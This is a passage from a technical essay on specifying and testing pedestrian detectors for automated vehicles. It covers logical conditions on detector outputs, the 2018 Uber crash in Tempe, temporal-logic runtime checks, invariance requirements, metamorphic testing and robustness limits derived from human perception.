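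The filter also cannot recover the 50 pedestrians whom the detector had already missed, because a necessary condition can only turn a "yes" into a "no". A sufficient condition can recover missed pedestrians by turning a "no" into a "yes", but it creates a false alarm wherever it is wrong.

Very few people are 8 feet tall, so most of the pedestrians whom such a filter deletes will be people of ordinary height whom the system has measured badly. A camera system can estimate height as

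H = h·Z / f

where h is the height of the object in the image in pixels, Z its estimated distance and f the focal length in pixels. An overestimate of Z makes H too large by the same proportion. An adult who is 1.8 m tall reaches the 8-foot limit if the system overestimates the distance by 36%, and the 9-foot limit if it overestimates by 52%. The generous limit therefore leaves room for measurement error as well as for tall people. It is also a weaker condition, and Salay and Czarnecki ask for the strongest one available. An engineer who follows that advice has to decide how much measurement error the condition must survive before deciding how strong it can be.

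### Posters, mannequins and the words "with high likelihood"

Some everyday objects test both conditions.

| Object | Listed body parts, standing? | Under 8 feet? | Pedestrian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a wheelchair | No | Yes | Yes |
| Life-size poster of a person | Yes, in a camera image | Yes | No |
| Mannequin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adult with a child on their shoulders | Yes | Usually | Yes |

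Salay and Czarnecki use the wheelchair user, along with a missing arm and a hidden head, to show that the description of a standing body is not a necessary condition for being a pedestrian. The condition can still be sufficient, but it does not settle whether the wheelchair user is a pedestrian, so the learned part of the component has to decide. The danger is that a developer treats the description as a definition and classifies everyone who does not fit it as a non-pedestrian.

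The poster and the mannequin meet the condition but are not pedestrians, so the condition is not sufficient. Lidar can show that a poster is flat, so an engineer could exclude it by requiring depth. But a mannequin has depth, so the condition would have to mention movement, body heat or surroundings to exclude it. Requiring movement would also exclude a person waiting at the kerb.

A child sitting on an adult's shoulders may reach the height limit of 8 feet (2.44 m) by raising an arm. An adult 1.85 m tall has shoulders at about 1.5 m, and a six-year-old sitting on them adds roughly 0.65 m, so the pair is about 2.15 m tall with the child's arms down. If the child raises an arm and the detector draws one box around both people, the filter may delete both.

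Salay and Czarnecki attach the words "with high likelihood" to both conditions. The qualifier concedes more than it may seem to. Their formulas hold for every input without exception, whereas the qualified sufficient condition only has the form

P(pedestrian | C_suf) ≥ 1 − ε

for some small ε that they leave open. This probability depends on where the vehicle is driving. Suppose 990 real people and 10 mannequins or posters meet the condition on a busy street during the day. The condition is then right 99% of the time. On the same street at night, with 5 people about and the 10 figures still in their places, it is right a third of the time. The wording has not changed, and neither has the classifier.

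The qualifier also means that a violation does not prove the classifier wrong. The object may be an exception to the condition, so someone has to examine the case to find out. This matters most in designs where a rule overrides the learned model. The sample requirement from Czarnecki allowed a probability of missing a pedestrian of at most 10⁻⁹. A height filter that wrongly deletes one pedestrian in a million would exceed that limit by a factor of a thousand, however good the detector is.

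### Constraints on data sets, outlines and surroundings

Some knowledge about pedestrians can help check a dataset even though it can't settle whether a particular object is a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of height, which may follow a known probability distribution. A large set of heights can contradict this distribution, although no single height can. Suppose pedestrians in a city have a mean height of 1.65 m with a standard deviation of 0.15 m, and a training set contains 2,500 different pedestrians with a mean height of 1.72 m. The standard error of the mean is 0.15/√2,500 = 0.003 m, so the gap of 0.07 m is more than 20 standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance. The collectors may have missed the children, or the annotators may have drawn the boxes too tall.

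The same check works on a detector's output during operation, where a sudden drop in mean height might mean that the camera has tilted or that children are leaving a nearby school. The calculation assumes independent samples, so a video that shows one tall man in 300 frames provides one height rather than 300. A data set can also have the right mean but the wrong distribution of heights, for instance if very tall adults balance missing teenagers.

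A pattern constraint, such as a formal outline that every image of a pedestrian must fit into, is a necessary condition on shape. One advantage of an outline is that a partly hidden person still fits inside it. But it must have room for umbrellas, suitcases, pushchairs and wheelchairs, so a motorcycle or a litter bin also fits.

Context constraints use an object's surroundings. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a pedestrian must be within X metres of the road and cannot be in a shop window, where a human figure may be a mannequin. To check such a constraint, the system needs the image, the answer and a wider representation of the situation, which might include a map and the positions of buildings.

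The shop-window rule cannot rely on image regions alone. A person walking along the pavement in front of a shop covers part of the window in the camera image, so the rule would place them in the window and delete a real pedestrian a few steps from the road. The rule is usable only if the system can tell that the person is nearer than the glass. The distance rule has a different weakness because it concerns relevance rather than class. Someone in a field 100 m from the road is still a person, and the planner can ignore them only until they start running towards the road.

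### The Uber crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 shows what can happen when software relies on the wrong context. On the evening of 18 March, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with an operator supervising. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) away. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software had classified her.

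| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
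| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time as she crossed the road, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted each object's path from the typical goal of its class and from its previous positions. It gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane, but gave a pedestrian an explicit goal only near a crosswalk. The software could still use observed velocity to predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block, but only if it detected the person continuously and kept the label "pedestrian". It also discarded an object's previous positions whenever the label changed, so each time it relabelled the woman, it lost the record of her walking steadily across the road.

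According to the NTSB, the system did not classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path correctly because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The report clearly explains how this caused the failed prediction. The cause of the failed classification is less clear, because the report describes the software assigning classes by fusing lidar, radar and camera data and does not mention distance from a crosswalk. The crash is therefore firm evidence that path prediction relied on an assumption about where pedestrians cross, and weaker evidence that a similar assumption affected classification.

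The assumption, written as a constraint, was roughly that pedestrians cross the road at crosswalks. Signs on the median directed people to do so, but the median also had a brick surface that looked like a path, and Uber's own operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while the cars drove themselves. Uber's vehicles had covered this route about 50,000 times. A traffic rule describes what people ought to do, so an engineer who turns it into a necessary condition has to check that people follow it. The Waterloo group's constraint, that a pedestrian is within X metres of the road, would have done no harm here, because the pedestrian was on the road.

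An earlier correct prediction would have left enough space to stop. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within these limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 45 mph. It was about 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. By the time the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time within these limits. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it was concerned about false alarms.

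After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and so that it kept an object's history when the object's class changed. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that this version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber's simulation tested several changes at once, so it does not show how much the crosswalk assumption contributed. The NTSB also partly blamed the operator, who was streaming a television show, and Uber's poor oversight of its operators.

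Engineers can still use distance from a crosswalk to lower the prior probability that an object is a pedestrian. That probability must never reach zero, because in Bayesian updating no amount of sensor evidence can raise it again.

### Constraints over time

The changing labels in Tempe were suspicious in themselves. A vehicle does not turn into an unknown object and then into a bicycle within three seconds, and a computer can notice this without knowing what the object is. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) is a formal language for such constraints. Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, give an example about cyclists:

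G( x. ∀id@x, (C(x,id) = Cyclist ∧ P(x,id) > 0.7) → G( y. (x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x+5) → (C(y,id) = Cyclist ∧ P(y,id) > 0.6) ) )

G means "in every frame from now on". The prefix "x." stores the number of the current frame as x, and "∀id@x" runs through all objects in that frame. C is an object's class, and P is the detector's confidence in that class. If the detector reports a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, the formula requires it to keep classifying the same object as a cyclist, with a confidence above 0.6, for the next five frames. For a cyclist in frame 80, the requirement applies through frame 85.

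Fainekos and colleagues applied the formula to the output of SqueezeDet, a neural network for object detection, on the KITTI collection of driving videos. The output violated the formula because it included no object labeled "cyclist" in frames 84 and 85. Nobody had to label the video to detect this violation, since the formula compares the detector's outputs only with each other.

They then relaxed the requirement so that the detector only has to report a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was. Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, a patent text on the method, reports that the same output satisfies this version. Whether the relaxation is harmless depends on the planner. A planner that only has to avoid people may not need to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians, but one that predicts speeds does, because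 a cyclist usually moves much faster. The physical distance covered by the 40-pixel tolerance also grows with distance from the camera. With a focal length of 700 pixels, it is about 0.6 m at a distance of 10 m and 2.3 m at 40 m.

TQTL assigns each formula a number as well as a verdict. A positive number means that the data satisfy the formula, and its size can show by how much. For example, if the only relevant comparison is between a confidence of 0.65 and a threshold of 0.6, the number is 0.05. Developers can use these numbers to find recordings in which a detector only just passed.

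The work from Arizona State University has to assume that each object keeps one identity number throughout the video. A tracker assigns these numbers, and it may fail. If it gives a cyclist a new number halfway across a junction, the formula is violated even though the detector labelled the cyclist correctly in every frame.

Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a tool that checks such constraints while the perception software runs. They used it in a driving simulator with two requirements:

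- if the detector reports an object with a confidence above 0.8 and the object is away from the edges of the image, the same object must appear in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7;
- an object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%.

With ten objects in view, each check took less than a millisecond per frame, and a camera that takes 30 images a second leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of object variables in a formula, so requirements that relate many objects would take longer to check. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured only computing time, so their experiment provides no evidence of how many detection errors the constraints would catch.

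The requirement about the previous frame does not apply to objects near the edges of the image, where new objects normally enter. But a person who steps out from behind a parked van appears in the middle of the image. The first confident detection of that person violates the requirement, although it is correct and urgent. An engineer may reasonably log such a violation, but a system that deleted the detection would delay braking.

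The printed formula for the overlap requirement is too weak. It only requires the previous frame to contain some object for which, if it is the same object as the current one, the boxes overlap. Any different object makes the "if" part false and so satisfies the formula, even when the box of interest has jumped across the image. Replacing "if" with "and" would give the intended meaning. Even when a requirement is written in a formal language, someone has to check that the formula matches the original sentence.

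Later work has made these languages more expressive. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) combines operators for space and time in one logic. It also identifies a part of that logic in which a computer can check recorded data in polynomial time, so the checking time does not grow exponentially as recordings get longer.

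### The grounding problem

Temporal constraints are easy to check because they refer only to labels, boxes and confidences that the software has already produced. For the same reason, a detector that labels a person as a lamp post in every frame can satisfy them all. The sufficient condition about arms and legs concerns the person in the image, and this makes it much harder to check. In first-order logic, a standard language for statements about objects and their properties, it reads

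Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I: Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′, h) ∧ Standing(I) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

In words, the image shows an object with two different legs, a torso, two different arms and a head, all connected, and the object is standing. Salay and Czarnecki's printed formula leaves the head out of "Connected" and has no clause for standing, although their English version includes both. The formula above adds them.

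The formula is exact, but a computer cannot evaluate it on an array of pixels without definitions of "Leg", "Torso", "Arm" and "Head". Nobody can completely define these in terms of pixels, just as nobody can for "pedestrian". A leg may be in trousers or under a long coat, or it may be a prosthesis, and tables also have legs. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem and relate it to the symbol grounding problem in cognitive science, which concerns how symbols get their meaning.

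The problem affects some conditions more than others. Once software has drawn a box around an object and estimated its distance, it can check the height limit with simple arithmetic. But the result depends on the box, and drawing the box requires deciding where the object ends. If a man is standing in front of a tree, a detector that merges the two will measure the height of the tree. Checking distance from a crosswalk requires little more than a map and a position, which helps explain why engineers like context constraints even when they are poor guides to behaviour.

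### Part models and learned checkers

Salay and Czarnecki reply by proposing a wire-frame figure with joints, which captures the same intuition about a human body and which software can fit to pixels. They point to the Deformable Part Model, a method that researchers had already used to detect pedestrians. It has a template for the whole object and further templates for its parts, and the parts may move relative to the whole at a cost. In simplified form, the score of a candidate is

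score = m₀(p₀) + Σ [ mᵢ(pᵢ) − dᵢ(pᵢ − p₀) ]

where p₀ is the position of the whole object, pᵢ the position of part i, m how well a template matches the image at that position, and dᵢ the penalty for moving the part away from its usual place. The software searches for the positions with the highest score and reports a pedestrian if the score exceeds a threshold. A raised arm costs a little, while an arm at ankle height costs so much that the candidate will probably fail.

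An engineer can look at a part model's templates and see roughly what it accepts. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that training examples still partly determine the model, but they count part models as a specification language because people can interpret them. In the best-known version, by Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues, annotators mark only whole objects and the training algorithm chooses the parts. A part may then cover a head and one shoulder, or a stretch of background between two legs, and need not correspond to any word in the formula. Neural networks are now more accurate than part models. Modern software that locates knees and elbows usually relies on neural networks too, so it connects those words to the image but lacks the interpretability that made part models attractive.

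A more recent approach keeps the words and uses a vision-language model to connect them to images. Such a model learns from a very large number of captioned images and can score how well a phrase fits a picture. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), Ravi Mangal, Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues presented a logical language whose conditions compare how strongly an image shows different human concepts. They used OpenAI's vision-language model CLIP to give the concepts a meaning, and built a mapping between CLIP's internal representation and the classifier's so that they could check conditions in ordinary words against the latter. They demonstrated this on a classifier for ten everyday categories of vehicles and animals, not on a pedestrian detector in traffic.

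For pedestrians, a condition in this style might require that every image with the answer "yes" shows legs more strongly than wheels. This condition is easy to read and a computer can check it, but it may fail for a wheelchair user or a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The vision-language model can ground the words of a condition just as readily when the condition is a bad one.

A checker trained on examples has the same specification problem as the pedestrian detector it checks. If it recognises each visible body part 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will find all six parts of a standing person in about 89% of cases (0.98⁶). When the rule is a sufficient condition, a missed part is fairly harmless, because the rule doesn't apply and the decision is left to the detector. False recognitions are worse, and they are unlikely to be independent, since a checker that accepts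 a leg on a poster will probably accept the arms and head as well.

Dividing "pedestrian" into parts is still useful because engineers can test a leg checker separately, on images where people agree about what is a leg. If they trained the checker on different data from the pedestrian detector, disagreements between the two can also help them find images to examine. Agreement is weaker evidence, since even different datasets may contain similar photographs, and both the checker and the detector may fail on the same unusual clothing.

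## Which changes to an image should leave the output unchanged?

A height limit or a list of body parts constrains a detector's output for one image at a time. An engineer can also constrain how the outputs for two related images compare. For example, if a detector reports a pedestrian in a photograph, it should still report one when the photograph is slightly darker. An engineer can require this without being able to define a pedestrian.

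Salay and Czarnecki define two constraints of this kind for a function F. An invariance is a change g to the input that must leave the output as it was, for every input I:

F(g(I)) = F(I)

An equivariance is a pair of changes, g to the input and g′ to the output. Whenever the input changes by g, the output must change by g′:

F(g(I)) = g′(F(I))

An invariance is therefore an equivariance in which g′ changes nothing. Suppose an object detector reports a pedestrian in a box whose left edge is at column 400 of the image. If g darkens the image a little, the detector should report the same class and the same box. If g moves everything 20 columns to the right, the class should stay the same, but the left edge of the box should move to column 420. *TigAug* (2025), a method for testing traffic-light detectors, uses both kinds of constraint. Adding artificial rain must not change the detector's output,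 but moving a traffic light in the image or changing its state must change the output to match.

Unlike a complete specification, which fixes the output for every image, a partial specification doesn't imply every invariance. For example, the conditions on height and body parts don't determine the answer for a photograph of a man sitting on a kerb, because he is under 8 feet tall and not standing. If ten versions of the photograph differ only in brightness, a yes-or-no classifier could give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different combinations of answers. Requiring invariance to brightness leaves two, all "yes" or all "no", but doesn't determine which is correct. Even a classifier that answers "no" to every image satisfies every invariance.

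### Shifting an image by one pixel

Salay and Czarnecki's example of an invariance is that shifting an image's content one pixel to the right should leave the output unchanged. Their definition covers every image, which makes the constraint false if taken literally. The shift pushes the last column of pixels out of the image and leaves the first column empty. If the only visible part of a pedestrian is an elbow in the last column, the correct answer to whether the image shows a pedestrian changes from "yes" to "no".

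The damage spreads from the border to every other image. For an image W columns wide, an engineer can apply the constraint W times in a row:

F(I) = F(g(I)) = F(g²(I)) = … = F(g^W(I))

If an image is W columns wide, shifting it by one column W times removes all of its original content. If the software fills the empty columns with black, the final image is entirely black. When each shift must leave the output unchanged, every image must therefore get the same output as a black one, and only a classifier that ignores its input can comply. Moving the last column to the front at each shift avoids this problem but may split a pedestrian between the two sides of the image.

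The usual fix is to add a precondition, such as requiring that the object lie at least one pixel inside the border. A chain of shifts then stops when the object reaches the edge. Another fix is to change the test images. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, moved each image around on a larger black canvas so that no part of it was cut off. For some changes, no fix exists. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection*, a 2025 work on cameras that estimate depth, gives the example of a camera turning 180 degrees. The new image shows what was behind the vehicle, so no g′ can compute the new output from the old one.

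Detectors do not satisfy the constraint even away from the border. Manfredi and Wang made four versions of each image, shifted by at most one pixel in each direction, and scored three detectors by average precision. This measure, which runs from 0 to 100 here, combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, across all confidence thresholds. RetinaNet scored 56.7 on the original images, 53.9 on the worst version of each image, and 59.0 on the best, a gap of 5.1 points between worst and best. The gap was 6.4 points for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. These gaps are bounds, since an ordinary shift would help on some images and hurt on others. The bound still matters for safety because a vehicle cannot control where in the image a pedestrian appears.

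Salay and Czarnecki recommend convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, for tasks that require invariance to shifts. But *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) calls it a misconception that modern convolutional networks are equivariant to shifts, meaning that their output shifts along with the image. The filters are equivariant, except at the image edges, but the networks also contain steps that keep only some positions, and a one-pixel shift can change what they keep. Using a newer design does not by itself remove the problem. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a standard vision transformer gave the same label after a random whole-pixel shift for 91.4% of images, while a version redesigned for shift invariance did so for 99.5%. The standard model's accuracy was 82.0%, but it fell to 70.9% when an image counted as correct only if the model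 labelled it correctly at every shift tested.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

Testers normally compare an output with the correct one, which for road images means paying people to label objects by drawing boxes. Metamorphic testing doesn't need these labels. The tester runs the component on an image, applies a change whose effect on the correct answer is known, runs the component again and compares the two outputs. If the change leaves the correct answer the same but the outputs differ, at least one output is wrong. Applying eight such changes to each of 10,000 unlabelled images gives 80,000 tests. Agreement between outputs is weaker evidence, because the component may have made the same mistake twice.

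For a detector, the tester also has to define when two outputs agree, since a box rarely stays on exactly the same pixels. A common choice is to require the same class and an overlap of at least half the area the two boxes cover together. A looser rule flags less harmless jitter but misses more real changes.

Two tools from 2018 brought the method to automated driving. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reports that DeepTest altered the lighting and weather in road images and looked for inconsistent behaviour in driving networks. Instead of simple filters, DeepRoad used images from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones. Both tools tested networks that steer a car, so their results provide little evidence about pedestrian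 detection.

More recent work automates further steps. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to create images with new weather, again to test a steering network. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to collect the relations. For each relation, its database lists the road type, the change to make and how the vehicle should then behave. One agent describes a scene, and another looks up a relation that fits. Someone still has to check that each relation is true, because a false one makes correct behaviour look like a fault.

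### What recent tests find

Studies of current detectors agree that when a change to the image causes errors, the detector usually misses objects and seldom reports the wrong thing, which matters for pedestrians. *ContextShift* (2026) rotated, shrank and otherwise altered individual objects and found that missed objects increased across models while false alarms stayed roughly constant. Enlarging an object helped slightly. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) added artificial weather to images for detectors that look for drones in the sky. Snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the rate of false detections barely changed. Drones are small and appear against an open background, so these figures do not apply to pedestrians on a street, although the type of error may.

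In the same experiment, average precision fell by only 8.1 points in snow and 6.2 in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that average precision combines results over all confidence thresholds and does not directly give the miss rate at the threshold a vehicle uses. An invariance requirement for pedestrians should therefore limit the increase in misses at that threshold.

Results on real weather are less uniform. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) took detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes and tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores for pedestrians were between 0.46 and 0.58 in fog and snow, and between 0.31 and 0.42 in rain and at night. The score for buses was 0.66 in fog, 0.20 in rain and 0.07 at night. "Bad weather" is therefore too coarse a category for a requirement. However,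 the comparison is not a metamorphic test, because the foggy and rainy images show different streets and people. Some of the difference in scores may come from the scenes rather than the weather.

### How large a change must a detector tolerate?

A perception component's output should stay the same when there is frost on the lens, but only up to a limit, since enough frost hides everything. Much earlier work on robustness considered only changes that people can barely see, which excludes most weather. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, derived the limit from experiments with people. If a change does not affect what people recognise, it should not affect the component's output either.

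In *Learning to Observe*, Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019) asked 120 people to tell an original photograph from a copy in which one object was brighter or darker. For each of 300 images, they estimated how large the change had to be before people chose correctly 75% of the time. A person may well notice that a car has become darker and still recognise it as a car, so a limit based on noticing would demand too little of a detector.

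**Measuring the change.** The strength setting of an image filter is a poor measure, because brightening a dark photograph reveals objects while brightening a pale one washes them out. Hu and colleagues therefore compare the original image x with the altered image x′ using two existing measures of image quality. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) is infinite if people cannot see the difference. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the visual information in x survives in x′, with 1 for a perfect copy and more than 1 for an improvement. The visual change is

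Δᵥ(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR = ∞ or VIF > 1, and 1 − VIF otherwise

A value of 0.84 means that VIF has fallen to 0.16, not that 84% of the car is hidden. The measure works for blur, noise, brightness and similar changes to pixel values, but not for rotations or shifts.

To avoid an arbitrary list of image changes, they started from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 ways in which light, air, objects, cameras and algorithms can cause computer vision to fail. They removed entries that a change to a single image cannot represent, such as those about timing, the algorithm or the number of cameras, which left 954. Of the 50 distinct image transformations in two software libraries, 45 matched an entry, and 31 of those could vary continuously in strength. They then kept one transformation for each entry covered, which left eight, so most of the checklist remains untested.

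About 2,000 people on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk saw images from ImageNet for 200 milliseconds each and classified each as "car" or "not car". Each transformation had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. This produced 40,000 answers for altered images and 40,000 for originals.

To set the limit on visual change, Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs of original and altered images by how much they differed visually and divided them into intervals. They then used a one-sided binomial test to compare people's performance in each interval with that on the originals. They did this once for accuracy and once for consistency, which is how often people gave the same answer to both images in a pair.

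| Transformation | Limit for correctness | Limit for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| RGB (colour channels) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The main text of the same work gives 0.8 and 0.86 for brightness, so anyone who reuses the limits should recompute them from the published data.

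The description of the test is also ambiguous. In one place, the limit is where people's performance drops by a statistically significant amount. In another, it is the first interval where the probability of a drop reaches 5%. The two rules can disagree when there are few answers. Suppose people answer correctly for 95% of the original images and for 92 of 100 altered images in some interval. The binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the drop is not significant and the interval stays within the tolerated range under the first rule. The second rule excludes the interval because the probability of a drop is well above 5%.

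The limits apply only to images like those in the experiment. When Hu and colleagues repeated it with the small, blurry images in CIFAR-10, the correctness limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Setting a limit for pedestrians seen through a windscreen would require a separate experiment.

### Staying correct and staying the same

Each limit belongs to a different requirement. Correctness-preservation requires the component to be at least as accurate on images altered within the limit as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires it to give the same answers on the altered images as on the originals, whether or not those answers were right. Even slight alterations change some answers, so the target for prediction-preservation is the rate of agreement measured when the images have hardly changed.

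Four photographs and their frosted copies are enough to separate the two. The answers are those of an imaginary pedestrian classifier.

| Photograph | Correct answer | Original | Frosted | Still correct? | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman on a crossing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Man behind a van | Yes | No | No | Was wrong, still wrong | Yes |
| Lamp post | No | Yes | No | Was wrong, now right | No |
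| Child on the kerb | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The classifier is right about two of the four original photographs and two of the four frosted copies, so it satisfies correctness-preservation. It detects the child only in the original, but it classifies the lamp post correctly only in the frosted copy, so its average accuracy stays the same. It gives the same answer before and after frosting for only two of the four photographs, so it fails prediction-preservation if the target is 100%. One of those two is the photograph of the man behind the van, which counts as a match because the classifier misses him both times.

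A classifier that answered "no" to all eight images would satisfy both requirements, because it would be right about the lamp post and wrong about the three people both with and without frost. Both requirements only compare a component's behavior on altered images with its behavior on clear ones, so a separate requirement must specify how accurate the component has to be on clear images. Prediction-preservation has the advantage that testers can check it without labels, as in metamorphic testing.

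Both are also weaker than the formula F(g(I)) = F(I), which allows no exceptions. Hu and colleagues constrain averages, so a component may fail on individual images as long as its average meets the constraint.

### Results on 13 models

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence. This sounds worse than it is. A model passes correctness-preservation if

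D + 1.645·σ ≤ 0

where D is its accuracy on originals minus its accuracy on altered images, and σ is the uncertainty of that difference. For the network ResNet50 under Gaussian noise, D was 0.0045 and σ was 0.0061, which gives 0.0145, a failure. But ResNet50 was already right about 99.53% of the originals. With the same σ, it would have needed an accuracy of 100.5% on the noisy images to pass. Larger test batches would shrink σ and make the test fairer to good models.

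The size of the drops in accuracy is more informative than the verdict. They were mostly between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points on ImageNet photographs and between 0.8 and 8 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy here also counts every correct "not car", so if few test images show cars, a model could miss many of those cars and still score close to 100%. Hu and colleagues attribute the failures to training data that did not cover the tolerated range.

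The models ranked differently on the two requirements. Under JPEG compression, one of the seven CIFAR-10 models came second in accuracy on an existing benchmark and second on correctness-preservation, but last on prediction-preservation. Compression changed which images it got wrong, similar to the imaginary classifier with the lamp post and the child.

A larger study by the same group, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), compared 21 models with 7,718 people on 14 types of image corruption across the whole range of visual change. No model matched human accuracy across the full range, and the gap was largest for blur. Further training on about 12,000 images raised an ordinary ResNet-50's average accuracy under glass blur from 0.468 to 0.647. This supports the view that the 2022 requirements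 are demanding but achievable with better training data, at least for recognising one object in a photograph.

### From recognising to detecting

A car needs to know where a pedestrian is as well as whether there is one. The 2022 definitions are general enough to cover detection, but the experiments only covered classification. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the method to detection by splitting it into finding an object and then naming it. For precision, the share of a detector's reports that are correct, the split is a multiplication:

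precision of detection = precision of locating × precision of naming what was located

People can locate and name objects separately, and each task gets its own limit. In a test on images of people, two detectors had the same average precision of 0.39. The first satisfied the locating requirement to a degree of 0.77 and the naming requirement to 0.84, while the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. Average precision alone would not have shown this difference. A developer whose planner brakes for any object might prefer the second detector because it scored higher on locating.

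A detector that satisfies both parts also satisfies the requirement for detection as a whole, but the reverse does not hold. If both precisions are 0.90 on clear images, their product is 0.81. In fog they might be 0.95 and 0.86, with a product of 0.82, so the detector would pass overall despite getting worse at naming. A requirement on precision alone would also allow the most common error in bad weather, which is missing pedestrians. A detector that reports fewer people has the same precision as before if its remaining reports are just as accurate. The requirement would also have to cover recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds.

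### Snow that hides the person

An invariance is valid only while the correct answer stays the same. Snow on the lens can change the correct answer by completely covering a pedestrian. Visual change, Δᵥ, does not reveal this because it is measured over the whole image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide who is 40 m away fills about 530 pixels of a 1920 × 1080 image, or 0.03% of it. Snow that hides exactly those pixels would barely raise Δᵥ, so the detector would still be required to find a person who is no longer visible.

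The limits come from people who looked at the altered images, so if frost often hid the car, people would fail too and the limit would come down. This safeguard works for photographs in which the car is large, but much less well for a distant pedestrian in a wide street. Testers can do better with artificial snow because they know where the pedestrian was before they added it, so they can measure the change inside the pedestrian's bounding box and discard pairs in which too little of the person remains visible.

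The discarded pairs still matter for driving. A person hidden by a snowflake is still on the road, and the vehicle must not drive as if the road were clear. "No visible pedestrian" is the right answer for that single image, so the system needs earlier images or another sensor to determine that someone is there.

### Artificial weather

Most tests of invariance to weather add the weather by computer. A common formula for fog, the Koschmieder model, mixes the colour of each object with the colour of the fog according to distance:

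observed = original · e^(−βd) + fog · (1 − e^(−βd))

Here d is the distance and β the density of the fog. With β = 0.03 per metre, 74% of an object's own light reaches the camera from 10 m away and 22% from 50 m. The formula assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere, and it leaves out glare from headlights and drops on the windscreen. A detector may fail on images made with this formula because of something that real fog never produces, or pass on them and then fail on a real road.

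Image generators produce more convincing weather but can change too much of the image. A generator that adds snow to a street may also turn a pedestrian into a snowdrift, and the tester would blame the detector for the change in output. The digital-twin study set the generator to alter images only slightly and instructed it to avoid results that looked "distorted, cartoonish, unrealistic", though such an instruction does not guarantee a realistic image.

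The reasons for using artificial weather are mostly practical. Real bad-weather collections are small (Foggy Driving has 101 images), and nobody can photograph the same moment on the same street with and without fog. Only artificial weather gives pairs that differ in nothing else. Testers can use these pairs to search for weaknesses easily and then confirm the important ones on real images, as the study of fog, rain, snow and night does for whole conditions. Passing a test on artificial fog alone is poor evidence of safety in real fog.

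### Several changes at once

Hu and colleagues set a limit for each change separately, but bad conditions usually occur together. A winter evening, for example, may bring frost, darkness and a dirty lens. An image with frost and noise each just under its limit may be impossible for anyone to read. Eight transformations form 28 pairs, and each pair would need its own range of strengths.

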